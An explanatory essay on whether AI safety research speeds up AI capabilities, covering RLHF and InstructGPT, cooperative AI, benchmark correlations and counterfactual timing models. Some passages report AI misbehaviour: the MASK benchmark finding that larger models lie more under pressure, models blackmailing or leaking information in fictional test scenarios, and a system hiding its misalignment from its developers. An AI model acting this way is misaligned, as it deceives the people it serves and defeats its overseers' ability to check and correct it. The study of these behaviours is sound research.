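# Capabilities Externalities of AI Safety Research, and When Cooperative AI Is Worth Faster Progress

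## What safety research, capability and cooperative AI mean

AI safety research aims to reduce the harm that AI may cause through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Some of this work also makes AI systems better at ordinary tasks, and so may hasten the arrival of the more powerful systems that worry many safety researchers most. Researchers call this side effect a capabilities externality. Anyone choosing what to work on therefore has to judge how much faster progress a given gain in safety is worth. Cooperative AI, a research programme that tries to build systems better at reaching and keeping agreements that benefit all parties, raises the same question because this ability also makes a system more capable.

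In January 2022 OpenAI put its alignment research into a product for the first time. Its language model GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, and customers had to word their requests carefully to get useful work from it. OpenAI's researchers trained it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the resulting InstructGPT models invented facts less often, wrote slightly less toxic text and followed instructions much better. OpenAI's raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. The accompanying paper, *Training language models to follow instructions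 with human feedback*, found very little loss of performance on public language benchmarks.

So the same training made the model both safer and a better product, and OpenAI made the new models the default for its customers. The announcement gives no revenue figures, but a model that people prefer to one about 135 times its size is cheaper to run and easier to sell. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, that unaligned or unsafe assistants are not good products, so developers already have a strong motive to work on alignment and safety. OpenAI also noted that a model that follows instructions better may follow harmful ones better too, unless it learns to refuse them.

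Safety research is defined by its aim, and it may have other effects too. The field includes hardening systems against attack, detecting abnormal behaviour, working out what goes on inside a neural network, and alignment. A system is aligned when it does what its operator intends. The literature often calls the operator the "principal", meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts. The operator's intentions need not be good, so an assistant perfectly aligned with a fraudster would help with fraud.

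General capabilities are a system's performance across ordinary tasks such as reasoning, coding, planning and answering questions. Developers can raise that performance by teaching a model something new or by drawing out what it has already learned. OpenAI thought InstructGPT's extra training mostly did the second, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training. The difference hardly matters to a customer, but it matters more to someone asking how much closer the work brought dangerous systems, because an ability the model already has may eventually be drawn out in some other way.

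Greater capability can make a model safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a page from an AI safety textbook, points out that more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful or unhelpful answers, but that the same improvement in reasoning may make them better at deceiving people.

### Getting the protection first

Most thinking about this trade-off goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that bans are weak, because someone will probably build any technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential. With some technologies, such as self-replicating nanobots, a single breach could be fatal. But people do have some influence over how fast different technologies arrive, and in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down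 dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biotechnology, that would mean speeding up vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Many writers now shorten the name to differential progress, meaning that protective technology advances faster, relative to dangerous technology, than it would by default. Because the definition is relative, a project can qualify even if it makes the danger arrive sooner. Suppose a danger would arrive in 2035 and the protection against it in 2038, leaving three years of exposure. A project that brings the protection forward by two years and the danger forward by one cuts the exposure to two years, from 2034 to 2036.

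The principle also doesn't settle which technologies to speed up and which to slow down. Bostrom included superintelligence in his list of technologies worth speeding up, because he thought humanity would have to face its dangers eventually and having it early would reduce other risks. Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues including Dafoe (2022) suggested in *Differential technology development* that research funders and regulators adopt the principle, and named AI as one of the risky technologies for which it looked most promising.

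Dafoe illustrates the idea with the seatbelt. People didn't need a combustion engine to see the value of restraining a passenger in a collision, so inventors could in principle have had the seatbelt ready before the car. Instead, drivers waited decades for it. Dafoe thinks the idea is very important and sees it as the foundation of AI safety as a field. But in the same interview, Dafoe gave two reasons to doubt that people can often act on it.

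One reason is that somebody has to spot two viable paths at a time when a little effort could change which one is taken. This should be rare, since knowing even one viable next step in a technology is enough to build a good business on. The effort must also go into something that others are not already doing. The other reason is that somebody has to foresee where each path leads, including the further technologies that will branch off from it, and people have a poor record of predicting even the direct effects of inventions.

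Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, replied that much of this doesn't apply to alignment. Nobody is campaigning for unaligned AI, so there is no need to identify two competing paths. The proposal is only to do more alignment work, which nearly everyone wants, than the market would pay for. Dafoe agreed that safety and alignment are good bets overall. Wiblin's reply seems right about the need for two paths, but it does less to address the worry about foresight. A seatbelt is an easy case partly because it doesn't make the car more powerful. InstructGPT also improved capabilities, and the researchers who worked on the method for several years before it reached a product would have had to predict that too.

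For a long time few people in AI safety looked closely at whether their research advanced capabilities. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, proposed a study of the question in *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, written when OpenAI's 2019 language model, GPT-2, was the latest cause of concern about misuse. Krueger described a rough consensus that safety researchers need not worry much about advancing capabilities, because someone else would probably do the same work within about six months. Krueger mostly agreed, having dropped several ambitious projects for fear of their effects and then seen others carry them out soon afterwards. But Krueger also suspected motivated reasoning and groupthink, because the consensus was convenient for people who wanted to continue their research. Krueger proposed that one to four people work on guidelines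 for when a researcher should worry and what to do about it, spending up to two years if early work looked promising.

Opinions have since diverged. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that anyone who advances capabilities for the sake of alignment needs overwhelmingly convincing arguments. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports holding capabilities back, but rejects the view that safety researchers should therefore give up on technical work. By November 2025, Krueger had started a non-profit called Evitable and published a post titled "AI is not inevitable", a view that differs from the argument that someone else will do it anyway.

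### Cooperative AI and its four abilities

Dafoe, who also helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation, sees the ability to cooperate as another safety feature, like a seatbelt. Some of this ability will develop by default, since an agent that cannot work with others is bad at many jobs. Investing early is a bet that AI systems will then have more of it, at any given level of general capability, than they would otherwise.

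*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out the programme, defines cooperative AI as research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. This is possible wherever interests at least partly agree. In a mixed-motive situation, the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as when a buyer and a seller both want a deal but at different prices. Chess and Go fall outside the programme because one player's gain is always the other's loss, so an agent that trains only on such games has no chance to learn to cooperate. Yet these games supplied many of AI's famous successes. Dafoe and colleagues sorted citations to multi-agent research and found that 10–15% of those in machine learning papers went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% of those in economics papers.

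They divide what cooperation requires into four abilities, and illustrate them with driving and with small games.

Understanding means taking account of what others believe, want and are likely to do. For example, a self-driving car has to judge whether a pedestrian hurrying along looking at a phone has noticed it. In another example, two researchers are each choosing between two problems to work on. One strongly prefers problem C, while the other is happy with either as long as they work together. If the flexible researcher doesn't know this and chooses the other problem, they end up working apart and both are worse off.

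Sometimes two parties know everything about each other's preferences and still need to communicate. In the game Stag Hunt, two hunters gain 1 each if both go after a stag. A hunter who goes after hares gets 0 whatever the other does, and one who goes after the stag alone loses 1.2. Hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the chance that the other hunter will come exceeds 1.2/2.2, or about 55%, so two hunters with no idea of each other's plans will both hunt hares. Talking solves the problem because if one says "stag" and the other believes it, the listener has good reason to come along, and the speaker then has good reason to keep to the plan.

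Talk helps much less when each side could gain by breaking its word. The parties then need commitment, meaning some way to bind themselves. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use, two players who cooperate get 1 each and two who defect get 0 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator loses 0.5. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 0.5 more by defecting, so both defect and get 0 when they could have had 1. This changes if one player can make a binding promise to cooperate if, and only if, the other does. The other player then gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, and so cooperates. Similarly, a driver may be willing to let another car cross the lane, but only if the other driver can credibly promise not to stop there.

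Finally, institutions are sets of rules that shape behaviour. They include conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, as well as informal norms, laws and courts. Institutions can change the game. Suppose a reputation system ensures that anyone who defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma never gets cooperation again. Defecting now earns 1.5 once and nothing afterwards, while cooperating earns 1 in every round. If the chance of a further round is always *p*, steady cooperation is worth 1/(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 1.5 when *p* is above one third. AI could help people design such rules. One of the paper's suggestions is congestion charges that adjust to traffic.

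### Skill, disposition and alignment

Together these abilities make up cooperative skill, the ability to find, agree on and keep arrangements that leave all the participants better off. The research programme is about this skill. Dafoe distinguishes it from a cooperative disposition, the tendency to be helpful, generous or considerate that people usually mean when they call someone "cooperative". If two people send AI systems to bargain for them, each wants a loyal delegate, not one that is generous with its owner's money. Both people do well if their loyal delegates are good at finding a deal that suits both owners.

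This kind of loyalty is alignment. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem because it concerns a system and the principal above it, and cooperation a "horizontal" one because it concerns several principals, all of whose preferences count. A system can have any one of the three properties without the other two.

Dafoe's example of alignment alone is a pair of booksellers on an online marketplace whose pricing programs each set a price based on the other's. Suppose, with invented figures, that one program charges 1.3 times its rival's price and the other charges 0.99 times its rival's price. Each rule makes sense to the seller who chose it, but every round of adjustment multiplies the price by about 1.29, so a $20 book passes a million dollars after 43 rounds. Dafoe recalls a real book whose price reached the millions this way. Neither seller wanted that result, so one could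 also call it a failure of alignment. Still, each program followed its seller's instructions, and both lacked any way to notice the spiral and agree to stop.

An AI assistant can have a cooperative disposition without skill or alignment. Suppose a tenant sends an assistant to negotiate the rent, and it offers more than the asking price out of pity for the landlord. The assistant is kind, but it has disobeyed the tenant and hasn't found an arrangement that leaves both sides better off.

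A system might also be skilled at cooperation while pursuing a goal its operator never gave it and caring nothing for anyone else. It could be excellent at understanding its counterparts, making deals with them, and keeping its word for as long as the deal served it. Wiblin compared this to the Mafia, whose members have no courts to enforce their agreements but cooperate intensely through social codes and careful screening of recruits.

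## What a capabilities externality is and how it can be measured

InstructGPT was plainly both a safety result and a better product, but most research is harder to classify. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines a capabilities externality by comparing three models. A researcher starts with model A and wants to improve it on some measure of safety, such as how well it withstands attacks. Model B does better than A on that measure but no better on ordinary tasks. Model C does better than A on both. The externality is the rise in general capabilities from A to C.

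B is safer than A, all else being equal. It is harder to tell whether C is safer, because greater capability can also make a model more dangerous. Hendrycks and Mazeika recall the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, under which an agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind.

A researcher's intentions don't determine whether the result looks like B or C. Training on people's preferences may start from a concern for human values. But when people compare summaries or code, they tend to prefer the smarter model's work, so the training pushes towards general capability. Capabilities work can also improve safety metrics. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of general data, makes models more accurate and improves several measures of robustness.

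### Comparing a method with the default

Ordinary AI progress already improves many safety measures, so Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether a method improves safety more than that progress would have anyway. They recommend measuring how much the method improves performance on its safety goal, and then how much it changes a measure that correlates with general capability, such as image recognition accuracy or Atari scores.

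Their example is anomaly detection, where a system flags inputs unlike its training data so that a person or a fail-safe can step in. A common measure, AUROC, is the chance that the detector gives a random anomaly a higher alarm score than a random normal input. Guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. Capability is measured by accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among ordinary image models, the more accurate ones also detect anomalies better, so plotting one measure against the other gives a rising line. A method that only makes a model more accurate moves it along this line, as ordinary progress would. Other methods improve detection with little change in accuracy, which puts the model above the line.

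Hendrycks and Mazeika write of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio" but give no formula. One possible formula divides the gain in AUROC, the safety measure, by the gain in accuracy, the capabilities measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that each extra point of accuracy usually brings half a point of AUROC. A method that adds 6 points of accuracy and 3 of AUROC has a ratio of 0.5, so it adds no more safety than its accuracy gain would usually bring. A method that adds 1 point of accuracy and 3 of AUROC has a ratio of 3, and 2.5 of its 3 AUROC points are beyond the usual gain.

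However, a ratio doesn't show how large the effects are. A project with ten times the effect on both measures has the same ratio but ten times the externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers who want to be more cautious use methods with hardly any effect on general capabilities.

Some researchers object that certain safety problems only appear in capable systems, so somebody has to build those systems first. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of other people are already building them, and that many neglected safety problems can be studied without doing so. The forum discussion *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues instead that current models are aligned well enough for ordinary capabilities work to make them more helpful in alignment research, and that the externalities are small compared with this benefit. The two-step test can't settle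 this disagreement because it measures the gain in capability but not the safety research that the more capable model might do later.

### How closely safety scores follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied similar thinking to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They studied how far a model's safety score follows from its capability, using 26 chat models and 27 base models (models not further trained as assistants) from the generation of Llama 3 and Mixtral. These models are all old now, so the results are best read as historical.

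For each model, they collected scores on twelve capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, and used this sum as the capability score. Among the chat models, it captured about 71% of the variation across the twelve benchmarks.

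The final step was to rank the models by capability and by each of about two dozen safety measures, all arranged so that higher meant safer. The Spearman correlation between two rankings is 100% if they agree exactly, 0 if they have no relation and −100% if one reverses the other. As a reference point, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues called anything under 40% low. Some of their results for chat models were:

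| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people vote for | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
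| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding harm in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer could raise its scores on these by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The negative correlations mean that some problems got worse as models improved. The one for biological weapons is nearly true by definition, though, because the benchmark tests knowledge and gives models lower scores for having it.

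These correlations describe tests, whereas a capabilities externality is an effect of research. More capable models score higher on TruthfulQA, but a new method for raising that score may not make a model more capable. Checking this requires applying the method to a model and measuring that model's capabilities before and after. Ren and colleagues doubted that researchers could be relied on to hold the model fixed, because earlier norms of this kind had eroded once a benchmark became popular. They preferred benchmarks that separate safety from capability by design.

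They also advised safety researchers to work on problems that will persist rather than those that bigger models will probably solve. This is sensible if the improvement comes in time and is large enough, but a rank correlation measures only whether models fall in the same order on safety as on capability. A safety score could rise with every increase in capability and still barely improve. The paper also mentions the "slope" of the relationship, but when adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) summarised the study in a forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the commenter nostalgebraist pointed out that the paper's methods section never explained the term.

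### Truthfulness in three parts

Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. An accurate model has correct beliefs. A calibrated model is right as often as its confidence implies. For example, rain falls on 70% of the days for which it forecasts a 70% chance of rain. An honest model says what it believes, even if the belief is wrong. Accuracy is a general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to concentrate on calibration and honesty.

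TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, measures mostly accuracy. Whether a calibration measure also tracks accuracy depends on its formula. Among chat models, the popular Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had only 20.1%. The Brier score combines calibration error with a term that depends on accuracy. In the simplest case, where a model is right a fraction *p* of the time and always reports confidence *c*, the score is (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), and lower is better. The first term is the calibration error, and the second shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. An overconfident model that is right 95% of the time but reports 99% confidence gets a much better score of about 0.05.

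*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) made honesty easier to measure by comparing a model's statements with its own beliefs. It has more than 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. In each example, one prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, and several neutral prompts ask about the same fact to establish what the model believes. The benchmark counts a statement as a lie if the model holds a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure.

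Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Accuracy and honesty are therefore separate parts of truthfulness, and bigger models tended to know more but lie more often. The size of the negative correlation is hard to interpret, because a model that evades the question or has no consistent belief is not counted as lying, and weak models may have fewer beliefs to contradict. Still, the result does not support the hope that scale alone makes models honest. The same team found that simple interventions, including changes to a model's internal representations, could partly improve honesty. A project that develops such interventions is much more like model B than a project that teaches a model more facts.

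### Why the choice of models and scores matters

Later studies make it hard to generalize about how safety relates to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how readily models use dangerous abilities and found that this tendency correlated only weakly with general capability. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through long tasks and found that more capable models were generally safer, at least among runs that ended in a clear verdict.

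Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that such results can depend heavily on how a benchmark is scored. They ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models and measured capability with two tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU and GPQA. In one of the safety benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and judges whether they are unsafe. The official score, which rewards catching unsafe records and penalises false alarms, had a 76% correlation with MMLU. The share of harmless records correctly called harmless, calculated from the same models' answers, had a correlation of only 16% with MMLU.

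Neither score is reliable alone, because a program can do well on either by always giving the same answer. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69 on the official score, which beats five of the 21 models with valid results, and one that always answers "harmless" gets a perfect mark on the other. A safety measure can therefore be independent of capability and still measure safety poorly.

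Small samples are another problem. Wang and colleagues found what looked like a trade-off between R-Judge and a benchmark of harmful tasks, but the correlation went from −64% with seven models to 2% with 18. In another comparison, more capable models seemed more inclined to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, but the correlation between capability and avoiding such behaviour was −44% among 21 models and only −16% among 40. Sample size also matters for *Safetywashing*. If a safety score were unrelated to capability, 26 models would still give a correlation beyond 39% in either direction about one time in twenty. The strong correlations in the table are well outside that range, but the true correlations for jailbreaks and equal treatment could easily be zero.

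Researchers disagree about which tests measure safety and which measure capability. *Safetywashing* treats Chatbot Arena as an alignment benchmark, but *PropensityBench* uses its leaderboard to measure general capability. *Safetywashing* also includes GPQA as a test for research on supervising advanced AI, while Wang and colleagues use it to measure capability. A method that raises a model's Arena rating would therefore count as a safety gain in one study and a capabilities externality in the other.

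The tests also have faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many models may have been trained on benchmark questions, which inflates their scores, and that most developers don't track or disclose this. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings, both technical and in how the tests relate to real risks. The two-step test is still worth running because a large jump on ordinary tasks is a clear warning, but a result near zero is much weaker evidence that the work is harmless.

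### When research gives something away without changing a model

Some research can help people build more capable models without changing any existing ones. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares four areas of safety work by the risks countries would take by sharing them. It distinguishes advancing capabilities globally from advancing a rival's capabilities relative to one's own.

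Verification means checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a training run used. It carries fairly little risk of advancing capabilities, because confirming a known fact seldom makes anything more capable, though some mathematical methods could reveal properties that the developers didn't know about. Shared protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents, also carry little risk, because they mostly record what all sides already know. Infrastructure is a more doubtful case, because software and computing clusters built for safety research can serve capabilities research with little change. But so much infrastructure already exists that the addition may be small.

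Evaluations can have a capabilities externality that the two-step test would miss. To find the limit of a model's abilities, evaluators look for ways to draw out its best performance, and others can then use the same techniques. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and which some developers later built into their products. The two-step test would still give an evaluation an externality of zero, because the evaluation itself only finds out what a model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly says that rivals have a shared interest in some work on testing for dangerous capabilities, but that methods for drawing out more of them could be sensitive to share.

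These are expert judgements about whole areas, and Bucknall and colleagues measured none of the effects. Their comparison is still useful because it covers what people can do with the research, which a before-and-after test of one model leaves out.

### Four ways safety work can speed things up

Benchmarks were made to detect one channel, direct technical gain, in which a method makes a model better at reasoning or coding, or shows others how to do so. Measurement works best when the gain is immediate and somebody has chosen the right tasks, and badly when an insight becomes useful only years later, in combination with other people's ideas.

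A model can become more commercially useful without gaining general capabilities. On public language benchmarks, the two-step test would have found no externality in InstructGPT, although people strongly preferred its answers. Honesty and reliability are valuable in the same way, because a company can give more work to an assistant that doesn't make things up. Sales would reveal this effect better than benchmarks, but a developer improves many features at once, so it is hard to tell which ones customers are paying for.

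A successful product can draw investment and attention to AI, as the debate about human feedback training illustrates. Research that nobody sells can do the same. Bucknall and colleagues note that a difficult evaluation may become a target that developers compete to reach, and that a precise test for a dangerous ability guides anyone trying to build it. Even a public warning about powerful AI may persuade some people that AI is worth investing in. Taken too far, though, this worry would count against any discussion of the danger. For most projects the effect is probably tiny compared with that of work aimed directly at capabilities, but it deserves more weight when a safety result also strikingly demonstrates what AI can do.

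Willingness to deploy is different because the harm may come from the success of the safety work. A developer that thinks a system has become safe enough may release it earlier, or release one it would otherwise have kept back. The danger to the world can therefore increase without any technical progress.

### Does safety work encourage risky deployment?

The argument that it does has four steps:

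1. A developer releases a system when it expects to gain more than it loses, and holds back one that looks too dangerous or fails too often to sell.
2. The developer would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it accepts more risk than would be right for society as a whole.
3. Safety research lowers the risk that the developer sees.
4. Some systems therefore become acceptable to the developer while they are still much too dangerous for everyone else.

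Suppose releasing a system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and the developer will tolerate 5%. Safety work reduces the risk to 4%, so the developer releases the system. If the developer would otherwise never have released it, the safety work has raised the risk from zero to 4%.

The weak point of this example is the assumption that, without the safety work, the system would have been withheld "for good". Let *q* be the chance that this developer or another would have released it anyway, at the original 10% risk. The risk is then *q* × 10% without the safety work and 4% with it, so the work reduces the danger whenever *q* is above 40%. If the work had cut the risk to 1%, *q* would only need to exceed 10%. More generally, when the work makes release certain, it helps if *q* is greater than the remaining risk divided by the original risk. The argument is therefore strongest against safety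 work that reduces the risk only slightly but greatly reassures developers.

Hendrycks and Mazeika responded to the worry about false reassurance by pointing out that many companies in 2022 had no safety research team. Such a company isn't waiting for safety research before releasing anything, so *q* is close to 1. They added that the field should guard against a false sense of security, as other industries do. That is good advice, but it doesn't cover what to do about a developer that would have waited.

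The claim that safety research lowers perceived risk is also too broad. An evaluation that reveals a model deceiving its operators makes the model look more dangerous and gives a cautious developer a reason to delay. Fixing frequent, visible faults makes a system look safer. For example, a company can't sell a household robot that injures someone every month. If researchers fix that fault, the company can sell the robot and pay for a more capable successor, whose worst failures may be ones the first robot was too limited to show. The developer becomes more confident because the old fault is gone, although that is little evidence about the new danger.

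Developers also use safety research differently. A careful company may adopt a new safeguard and lose time, while a careless one ignores it and moves ahead. In that case the safety work slows deployment, but perhaps at the wrong company. Rules that bind every developer would help with this problem and with the gap between the risks a company will take and the risks society should accept. That gap is the most convincing part of the argument, and it would exist even without safety research.

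How much of the argument holds depends heavily on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. If the problem is moderately hard, additional research can cut the real risk by a large factor, and *q* doesn't need to be high. If it is very hard and developers don't realise this, the same research may barely change the risk while removing the visible failures that would have made them stop.

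## The counterfactual test, with human feedback training as the hard case

Comparing a model before and after a change shows what a method adds to that model, but somebody else might have found the same method a few months later. The counterfactual test accounts for this by measuring a project's counterfactual shift, which is how much sooner a capability arrives than it would have without the project. If a safety team publishes a training method in January that a commercial laboratory would otherwise have found in July, the shift is six months. The project is responsible only for those six months, though the size of the improvement still matters, because a major improvement does more harm by arriving early than a minor one.

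The idea is familiar from debates about careers. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If another surgeon would have taken the job and saved 90 of the same patients, the first surgeon's choice of career saved only ten. The organisation once made this argument central to its advice but later gave it less weight. A skilled job often stays empty when the best candidate turns it down, and some people had used the argument to ignore the direct harm their work would do. Both warnings apply to research. There may be no other team able to do the work, and a researcher who wants to do it despite the harm has a motive to assume that there is one.

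Todd (2012) adds, in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, that the replacement surgeon would have left another post, which a third person would then have filled, so the choice sets off a chain of replacements. Similarly, a safety team that finds a method first saves a commercial team from having to find it. If ten commercial researchers would have spent six months on it, they now have five person-years for other work, some of which will probably advance capabilities too. A full account of the externality would include those advances.

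The test also needs to specify which event a project might bring forward: the invention of a method, the release of a product that uses it, or the arrival of AI powerful enough to be dangerous. A project can bring these forward by very different amounts, and much of the dispute about RLHF comes from people talking about different events.

### The same discount applies to the safety benefit

A project that others would soon have done brings little harm and little safety. If it moves both a capability and a safety method forward by *s* months, and each month of earlier capability does harm *h* while each month of earlier safety does good *b*, the net effect is *s*(*b* − *h*). A smaller *s* shrinks this effect but can't make a harmful project beneficial. "Someone else would have done it" is therefore a weak defence, because a researcher who uses it to dismiss the harm has to dismiss the benefit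 as well.

The result can change when the project speeds up the capability and the safety method by different amounts. Suppose the market would have produced the capability three months later and the safety method three years later. The project then brings three months of harm and three years of benefit.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe advises looking for safety research that the market would not do in time. Developers have a commercial motive to make assistants safe, so extra money spent on the same problems achieves less than it seems to. They have less reason to solve a problem that today's products don't have. Dafoe's example is a system that can hide its misalignment from its developers. This might be a new kind of problem, and it might first appear around the time failure becomes most dangerous.

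A safety project can be worthwhile even if the market would eventually have done the same thing, because the market may do it too late. If the market's solution would come a year after it is needed, bringing it forward by a year could be extremely valuable. But if the market would solve the problem five years before anyone needs the solution, solving it seven years before adds little, except where other safety work builds on it.

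Wiblin raised with Dafoe the complaint that safety researchers may have wasted their time or made things worse by developing RLHF, because it made AI commercially valuable. Wiblin himself answered that somebody had to develop the technologies that make advanced AI work, so safety researchers would at best have delayed progress by leaving them alone. That may be true, but the counterfactual test is meant to determine how long the delay would have been.

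### Do small early gains grow into large ones?

Conjecture, an AI safety company, argued in February 2023 that a small early increase in AI progress can open a gap that keeps widening. According to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, progress often follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential until researchers have exhausted the current approach. Conjecture drew a graph in which a curve raised slightly near its start reaches the first lethal AI system well before the original curve does.

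Rohin Shah, who works on the safety of advanced AI at DeepMind, objected that the increase on the graph wasn't small, because it brought the catastrophe closer by a third to a half of the time remaining. Shah argued that it therefore represented as much progress as everyone else combined would make in that time, and asked for equations and numbers. Conjecture replied that it had drawn the graph only as a reminder that effects compound, and that nobody understands progress well enough to model it properly. Shah answered that in an exponential model, compounding makes no difference to the date.

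The mathematics is short. Let *C* be the level of capability, and suppose that it grows in proportion to itself:

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*

Starting from *C*₀, capability reaches a dangerous level *D* after a time ln(*D*/*C*₀)/*k*. Now let a project raise capability at the start by a fraction *g*, from *C*₀ to (1 + *g*)*C*₀. The time falls to ln(*D*/((1 + *g*)*C*₀))/*k*, which is earlier by

ln(1 + *g*)/*k*

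If capability doubles every six months, *k* is ln 2 divided by 6, or about 0.116 a month. A 1% gain then moves the date by 0.086 months, or about 2.6 days. The shift is the same whether the gain comes one year or ten years before the threshold. The absolute gap between the raised curve and the original grows, but both curves also climb faster over time, so the raised curve stays 2.6 days ahead.

Conjecture's own example was a discovery worth $2 billion of extra investment, which compounds at 20% a year and reaches $12.4 billion after ten years. If the field started with $100 billion growing at the same rate, it would have $619 billion by then, and the addition would still be 2% of that. Throughout the decade, the field would reach any given total about 40 days earlier than without the discovery.

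A commenter in the discussion under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* accepted this but suggested that compounding might matter in a hyperbolic model. In such a model, growth speeds up so sharply that capability becomes infinite at a finite date. The simplest version is

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*²

Its solution is 1/*C* = 1/*C*₀ − *kt*, so capability becomes infinite after a time *T* = 1/(*kC*₀). Raising *C*₀ by a fraction *g* cuts this time to *T*/(1 + *g*). The date therefore moves by

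*T* × *g*/(1 + *g*)

With five years left, a 1% gain brings the date forward by about 18 days. Early gains do count for more on this curve, since the same 1% brings it forward by 36 days with ten years left and by less than four days with one year left. This only illustrates how much the shape of the curve matters. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence that AI progress is hyperbolic, and no real capability becomes infinite.

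Shah's method still works in the hyperbolic case. Shah proposed estimating how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same gain at the time, and using that as the shift. In the hyperbolic model, the field would have needed those same 18 days to gain 1% by itself. The rule works whenever the speed of progress depends only on how far the field has got, because a sudden gain then moves everybody further along the same path. An early 1% gain brings later progress forward by more time because progress is slower early on.

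The rule fails if a project changes the speed of progress as well as the level. Suppose growth is exponential with 60 months left, and a successful product attracts enough money and talent to raise *k* permanently by 1%. The date again moves by about 18 days, but this time an earlier change has a larger effect. Conjecture's argument would have been better if it had focused on this possibility. The rule can also overstate the shift, because some things that AI needs, such as chip factories and trained researchers, take years to produce however good the latest method is.

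There is a little evidence on whether advances speed up later progress. A researcher at AI Impacts, which studies technological trends, reported from unpublished work that large past advances in AI and other technologies did not seem to affect the percentage rate of progress afterwards. This fits the exponential model with a one-off jump. But the dataset was small, the analysis used no rigorous statistics, and most of the trends were already close to exponential.

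### Why safety researchers developed RLHF

In RLHF, people compare a model's answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then use its predictions in place of human judgments to train the first model further. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write or select good answers and the model learns to imitate them.

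Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and led its language model team for part of that time, saw the method as a first step that was bound to run into trouble once people could no longer judge whether a system's actions were good. He was interested in solutions such as giving the human judges help from other AI systems. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more ordinary reasons, so few cared about the deeper problem. Making the basic version work was meant to get people working on solutions to it.

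Christiano defended this decision in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT made RLHF famous. Christiano argued that commercial developers would certainly have adopted the method once it mattered to their products, and that imitation worked nearly as well in the meantime. Safety researchers are also a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so they probably account for only a small part of its progress.

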